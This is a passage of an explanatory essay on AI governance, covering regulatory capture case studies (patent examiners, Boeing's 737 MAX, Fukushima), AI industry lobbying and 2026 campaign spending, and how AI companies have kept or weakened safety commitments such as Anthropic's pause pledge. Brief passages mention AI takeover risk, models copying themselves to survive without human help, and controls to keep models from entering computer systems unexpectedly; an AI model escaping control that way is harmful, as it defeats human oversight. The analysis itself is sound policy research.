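Lessons about how organisations behave carry over best, because people run AI companies too and may hide mistakes to avoid blame. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports borrowing aviation's protected incident reports and independent investigators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists organisational failings that helped cause earlier disasters and argues that AI developers pay too little attention to them.

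Aviation tolerates occasional failures, but that approach carries over to AI only for harms that humanity can survive, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. If a failure could end in an AI takeover, developers would have to show that a system is safe before they build it. Aviation regulators can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of flights, but AI developers have no comparable records.

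A clean safety record is weaker evidence for AI than for nuclear weapons, and it wasn't strong evidence even for nuclear weapons. Each new generation of models can do things that the previous one could not, so a safe year with the old models is little evidence that the new ones are safe.

More general reassurance from history is even weaker. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) observes that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to the internet. But that record would look the same whether humanity had been careful or lucky, because nobody would have survived to write about a disaster that killed everyone. Makrehchi himself thinks AI could bring extreme risks that break the pattern.

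Control over a scarce ingredient works for AI, but only for a while. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests using the governance of genetic engineering as a model instead. An ability can move from the first category to the second in less than a year, once an open-weight model matches it. Governments would then have to rely on finding misuse early and limiting the damage, as they do with disease outbreaks.

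## How far regulators have served the industries they oversee

Rules on AI will protect the public only if officials are willing to enforce them against rich companies. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture predicts that officials will often favour the companies instead, and people on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of wanting that. Few offer evidence that could distinguish capture from incompetence or honest disagreement.

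### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a standard of proof with three parts. Someone who claims that an industry has captured its regulator should:

1. say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that somebody could show them to be wrong
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

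Defining the public interest is hard because people disagree about what is good for the public. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests basing the definition on the laws Congress has passed, then asking whether a regulator pursues the goals in those laws.

Almost every rule benefits somebody, so showing that an industry benefits from a rule doesn't prove that the regulator was serving that industry. For example, large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they wanted the rule kept because it would keep out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived because the public supported it or because American laws are hard to change.

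Lobbying doesn't prove that an industry has captured its regulator either. It shows that a company wanted something and tried to get it, but the company may have failed, or officials may have planned to do the same thing anyway. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view. His letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as evidence of capture, shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

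The standard for proving capture is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, is probably the strongest American case, but they question whether the evidence proves that the airlines caused the policy. Failing to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is independent, especially when companies and officials can meet in private.

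Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. If lobbying weakened a safety rule so that it saved 600 lives a year instead of 1,000, that would be weak capture, and abolishing the rule would lose the 600 lives a year it still saved. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and say that people who discover capture are often too quick to recommend deregulation.

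### Patent examiners and their future employers

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) asked whether examiners are lenient with firms that might hire them.

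The researchers linked more than a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and to the firms that hired those examiners. Their strictest comparison allowed for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's success with other examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not easily pick the best ones from a favourite firm.

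Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. If other firms got about 67 patents from 100 applications, an examiner's future employer would get roughly 76 to 79.

An examiner might simply admire a firm, approve its applications for that reason and later join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- Examiners also favoured firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They granted these firms about 5 percentage points more patents.
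- The favour to future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak ones.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

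These results are hard to explain unless the prospect of a job affected decisions. But they come from a single agency, and a bad patent does much less harm than an unsafe reactor. People who later became patent practitioners handled only 7% of the applications.

Tabakovic and Wollmann conclude that their results indicate capture, but they define it more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do. They found no evidence of deals, and an examiner who hopes for a job could favour a possible employer without any encouragement. The study gives strong evidence that decisions shifted in the firms' favour, but much weaker evidence that the firms tried to cause this.

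### When the prospect of a job makes officials tougher

Industry can also reward strict officials with jobs. Ed deHaan and three colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, through 284 accounting cases. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary of the study, law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. A lawyer who wins difficult cases for the government has shown skills that a defence firm will pay for.

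DeHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with each other and did not find that they treated future clients differently, while the patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Both studies' findings can hold in one agency. Patents from examiners who later left for industry received 6–9% more citations than those from their colleagues, so these examiners may have been better at their jobs except when a likely employer was involved.

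Earlier studies of bank examiners also tended not to find capture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) reviews research on several agencies and finds that conclusions about the revolving door differ by agency. Banning officials from industry jobs could do harm because it might discourage talented people from joining the government. A narrower rule could stop officials from deciding cases that involve a firm where they are seeking a job.

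### What Boeing did not tell its regulator

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, let Boeing do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The agency has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. These employees still depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue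 pressure.

A committee of the US House of Representatives published the results of its own investigation in September 2020. It found that Boeing had kept important facts from the FAA:

- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Regulators' guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
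- Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this when they agreed to leave the program out of the pilots' manual.
- A warning light for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the only person prosecutors charged.

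An agency can act only on what it knows, so Boeing's deception does not prove that the FAA was serving the company. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA's conduct after the first crash is stronger evidence that it put Boeing's interests first. In December 2018 the agency estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The House committee also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers on other safety questions at Boeing's request.

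In October 2018, after manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, Congress passed a law that expanded it. That law cannot explain the MAX's approval, which the FAA had given in March 2017. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the inquiries show a safety failure and that Boeing worked to get the decisions it wanted. They do not establish how much of the failure came from industry influence and how much from understaffing and poor communication within the FAA.

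American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each problem. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose critical safety information, gives the FAA a say over which company employees act on the agency's behalf, and allows fines for managers who interfere with them. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them.

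### Collusion before Fukushima

The clearest official finding of regulatory capture comes from Japan. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. Its July 2012 report concluded that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It called their relationship a typical example of regulatory capture.

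By 2006 TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not require it to. In 1993 another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long power failure, and then asked the power companies to write the justification.

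American regulators required extra emergency measures at nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Japanese agency learned of them but never passed them on to TEPCO. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the Fukushima accident.

This evidence comes closer to the standard than the Boeing case does. For nearly two decades, the regulators repeatedly neglected their duty to keep reactors safe. The commission also found that the power companies had lobbied them to weaken or delay new requirements. The agency had little independence because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

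A government inquiry that reported the same month put more weight on a "safety myth," a shared belief that a severe accident would not happen. Officials who believed this would have made many of the same decisions without pressure. The two explanations can also both apply, since regulators who rely on an industry for information are likely to adopt its beliefs.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a more independent regulator, and most of the country's reactors stayed shut for years while the new regulator checked them against stricter rules. Both the Japanese and the American inquiries followed disasters, so they can show how a regulator failed but not how often regulators under similar pressure do their jobs.

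### Counting influence over AI policy

Research on AI has mostly documented how companies try to influence policy, and much less how far they succeed. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about US policy on general-purpose AI. These were the methods they mentioned most often:

| Method | Interviews | What it means |
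|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 of 17 | Lobbying and other direct contact with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 of 17 | Influencing researchers on whom officials rely |
| Information management | 9 of 17 | Choosing what to tell officials and what to withhold |

The experts worried most about weak or missing rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. In Stigler's best-known examples, companies instead used strict rules to keep out competitors.

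A count of interviews does not measure how much influence each method has. The study also describes the debate in 2024, and none of the three groups interviewed was from industry. Wei and colleagues did not try to decide which policies would count as captured, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. They also regard some industry involvement as necessary, since companies know things about AI that officials need to learn.

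Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, including lobbying, bribery, hype and retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances. Among the most common were attempts to shape public debate and breaches or disputed interpretations of existing laws. The most frequent argument for looser rules was that regulation stifles innovation.

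The results depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. Researchers who study capture had collected 25 of them, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. News also leaves out meetings that no reporter hears about, and it over-represents disputes that make good stories.

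The categories were hard to apply. Two people labeled each article separately, and their labels matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles and didn't overlap at all for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which can correct mistakes but doesn't show that another pair of readers would reach the same total.

Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's standard. A chief executive who complains about red tape is trying to influence policy, and a company that breaks copyright law is avoiding a rule, but neither has necessarily changed what a regulator does. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. The 249 instances are useful as a catalogue of tactics but not as a count of captured decisions.

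### The fight over state AI laws

The campaign against state AI laws is a good test because its aims and much of its funding are publicly known. Several states have passed AI laws, while Congress has failed to agree on a national one. Many technology companies want a single set of federal rules that would override, or "pre-empt," state laws.

Large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year halt to state AI regulation but lost the first big vote on it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed halt from a budget bill.

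In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with much the same goal. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also called for a bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation, but a president cannot strike down a state law without Congress or a court.

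Whether the order goes against the public interest depends on what would replace the state laws. A strong national law could protect people in every state and spare small companies the cost of following many different rules. Overriding state laws without replacing them would remove protections. A reasonable test is whether people end up with at least as much legal protection from serious harm as they had before. By that test, the order had a limited effect on the law, though it moved federal policy in the industry's direction.

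The evidence of a change in the law is firmer in New York. The same month, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an AI safety law after negotiating amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies had pressed her to weaken the bill. But the amendments also brought it closer to California's law, and she might have wanted the rules to match for reasons unrelated to that pressure.

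Official records show that companies tried to influence policy. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. Election records show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Trump's main political fund, MAGA Inc., a few months before the executive order.

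It is harder to show that any of this caused the order. Trump wanted to beat China in AI and disliked regulation in general, so he might have signed it without the donations. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them. The evidence makes industry influence plausible. Documents or testimony from the people who drafted the order could make the case much stronger or weaker.

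### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy in the November 2026 elections, and technology money paid for much of both. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties who oppose a "patchwork" of state AI rules. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports, based on federal election records, that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic.

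NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

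The win rates are a poor measure of the money's effect, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that shortly before the election only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The article also notes that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors, so the official records are incomplete.

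In June, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. His defeat is the industry's best-known victory, but it is poor evidence that industry money decides elections. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit.

Industry-backed candidates also lost in places where they should have won easily. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite support from committees linked to Leading the Future. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays a TechCrunch report that two other Republicans the network supported, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

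*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) interprets the election results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll did say AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats did well across the country, and a swing of that size would have defeated many Republicans whatever their views on AI.

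AI companies are divided over regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety law in 2025, although the law applied to it, and then funded candidates who wanted more rules. Such rules might still favor Anthropic over its rivals. But when companies fund both sides, legislators who support regulation can get help if opponents attack them.

Two kinds of influence also don't show up in election results. First, a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce an AI bill, and there will be no record of that decision. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers in this way, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Second, money spent on candidates who were going to win anyway can buy their goodwill. The campaign finance lawyer Saurav Ghosh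 told Scripps News that he expected the spending to pay off once the new Congress took office in January 2027.

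## Whether AI companies keep their safety promises

Where lawmakers do not set rules, the public has to rely on AI companies' voluntary commitments. Companies make these commitments in public, so outsiders can check at least some of them.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

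- have staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of their trained models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do safely
- study the risks of AI to society
- use AI to work on society's greatest problems.

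Some of the wording was too vague to check, such as the promise to "empower" safety teams. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched documents the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave each company a point for every indicator its documents showed it had met.

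The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The three indicators were security practices, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limits on who can reach the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, earned no points for this promise.

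A company that published nothing got the same score as one that did nothing. If one company met all 30 indicators but published evidence for only 15, and another met 15 and published evidence for all 15, both would score 50%. The study therefore measures openness as well as conduct. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The 17% is alarming, but of all the scores it is the least informative about what companies did.

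The scores could also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents, so a company could earn points by exaggerating. Companies also got credit for things they would have done anyway, so the study cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour.

Some promises barely applied to the companies that made them. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few model weights to protect. The July 2023 version of the promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available, and many companies never built one that powerful.

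The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. This is partly a result of the scoring method, because two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be more precise, fit each company's role, and include a public report on what the company did, perhaps after six months.

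### What safety frameworks promise

None of the 30 indicators covers what a company will do if its tests find a dangerous ability. Safety frameworks do, by naming the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them.

Anthropic published an early AI safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Its safety levels were modeled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at level 2, where a model might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

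Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 model, it would have enough security that criminals would be unlikely to steal it. It also promised to ask experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, and to release it only if they failed. It did not yet know what level 4 should involve, but promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model.

The policy also included a margin for error. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of the danger point.

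OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Through these laws, the promises therefore had some influence on companies that never made them.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's strongest promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its precautions fell behind its models. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also said that a model would not count as safer just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement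 responding to the British government, the company called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

Anthropic first loosened the details of its safety policy. In a review published in October 2024, it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new version raised the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because Anthropic thought researchers could not yet measure it reliably.

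Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But under its pre-February 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the level 3 safeguards were not ready in time. In May 2025, the month it first activated those safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

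The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
| If rivals' models are just as dangerous | This is no excuse | Anthropic may take it into account, with its board's approval if it plays a major role |
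| Precautions for future models | Anthropic must have them in place before going further | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Publications | Test results, where possible | Safety goals, and a report on risks every three to six months |
| Outside checks | Experts try to misuse level 3 models before release | Outside reviewers assess some risk reports, and a yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures |

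Anthropic must still delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

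Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where caution is most likely to fail in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Both may also be rare. Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead if its rivals are only months behind. The other condition requires good evidence about every rival. If there are four of them, and each independently has a 70% chance of providing it, the chance that all four do is

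0.7^4 ≈ 0.24, or about 24%.

In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July it had published version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This is more encouraging than saying nothing, but Anthropic could decide not to pause without breaking its word.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

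In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) said the original policy had worked in some ways, by pushing staff to build better filters against weapons misuse and encouraging other companies to adopt similar rules. But the company also gave several reasons for giving up the unconditional pledge.

The main argument was that a single company cannot make AI safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone."

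The tests had also proved hard to interpret. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped, and the strictest precautions might be impossible for one company to take. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining level 4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

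Critics disagreed about how much credit Anthropic deserved for its openness. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments," but that admitting this was better than quietly breaking them later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harsher, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

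Someone at Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people had misread the original. The post points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The board could indeed amend the 2023 policy, but the policy's emergency exception covered much narrower circumstances than ordinary competition from other companies. Anthropic had also said it would not use rivals' models as an excuse, so readers had good reason to take the pledge seriously.

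Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and the race model supports it. But Anthropic had anticipated competition. Its 2023 policy mentioned the danger of a "race to the bottom" and, for that reason, ruled out competition as an excuse. The argument about unclear tests is weaker. Doubtful results make it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, as Anthropic says, but they don't justify Anthropic being less careful itself. When it was unsure whether a model had reached level 3, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

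Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what we think it promised. It changed the policy openly, and said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. But a pledge to pause protects people only if it still applies when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected to face that situation.

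### The other developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

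Conditional promises are fragile because one company can release all the others. Suppose three developers each promise to keep a precaution as long as the other two do. If one breaks its promise by dropping the precaution, the other two can drop it as well without breaking theirs.

The frameworks also rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives want. xAI has no procedure for using its thresholds to decide whether to release a model. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral have not published a framework.

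### The grades from outside reviewers

The index gives the broadest picture of how companies behave, though it comes from an organisation with a cause. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. For the Summer 2026 edition it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Most are professors, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These are some of the results:

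| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
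| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems. Those companies got better grades than the rest mainly for doing research and supporting outside researchers.

The reviewers judged companies against their own view of what safety requires, so a company could get a bad grade without breaking a promise. No company has promised to have solved the control of superhuman AI by 2026. The D+ grades are therefore better evidence of whether the safeguards are adequate than of whether the companies are honest.

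The institute's own views may have affected the results. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering its survey, which four of the nine did not do, and on another for endorsing the institute's own call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Both indicators belong to the information sharing category, so they can't explain the poor grades for existential safety. Reviewers who worry a lot about AI would probably give every company lower grades, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

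The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. Like the study by Wang and colleagues, the index relies largely on what companies disclose. The institute could not verify the companies' claims or assess how well they protect model weights.

According to the index, none of the companies had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model would help someone cause serious harm, and almost none had a truly independent body review its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use." A model that is dangerous to the company's own systems could already have harmed them by then.

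### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers of checks: internal controls on AI models, a team inside the company to monitor their safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to review whether the company complies. A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty.

At first the companies had no deadlines for these steps. On 3 December officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and announced some, as CNA (2026) reported:

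| Date | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do so |

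All of these dates were still in the future when the White House announced them, so it is too early to tell whether the accord has been kept.

The accord avoids one weakness of the 2023 promises, because a company has either hired an auditor by 31 December or it hasn't. The auditor's duties are much less clear. Each company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, because the firms selling securities paid for the ratings. The index's reviewers were already concerned that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers.

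The December announcement set dates for creating these checks but not for publishing the results. If the auditors' reports stay secret, outsiders will again have to judge the companies by what they choose to disclose. The accord also covers only American companies, and none of the four companies in the index that lack a safety framework signed it.

### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

A cynical explanation for this record is that companies keep a promise while it is cheap and drop it when it becomes expensive. If so, we should find that they have kept most of the cheap promises and few of the expensive ones:

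| Promise or policy | What happened | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did, but Mistral and Z.ai did not | Low |
| Add safeguards against weapons misuse at level 3 | Anthropic did so in May 2025 | Moderate |
| Protect model weights | Most companies have published no evidence | High |
| Refuse military work | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans | High |
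| Pause if safeguards fall behind | The same four companies weakened or dropped the pledge | Very high |

The pledge to pause fits the explanation best. Anthropic comes close to agreeing, since it says it added the level 3 safeguards at "reasonable costs" but might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The new safety goals fit too. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of them, by launching some ambitious security research projects and by completing an internal report on how long to keep data. It met the first by launching the projects, which is much easier than succeeding at them, though it did replace that goal with more detailed ones.

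But companies have also broken promises that would have cost little to keep. Mistral and Z.ai both promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Writing one costs very little compared with training a model, but neither company had published one by June 2026. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, scored lowest in the study of the White House promises. If it was keeping its promises, a few pages of documentation could have raised its score.

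Companies have sometimes made real sacrifices, too. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 although no law required it to. However, a company can also gain customers and recruits by being seen to make a sacrifice.

A promise may protect people less than it seems to, even when it is expensive to keep. According to the index, Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the company's model, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If a company can't see how a customer uses its model, it can't be sure the customer respects its limits.

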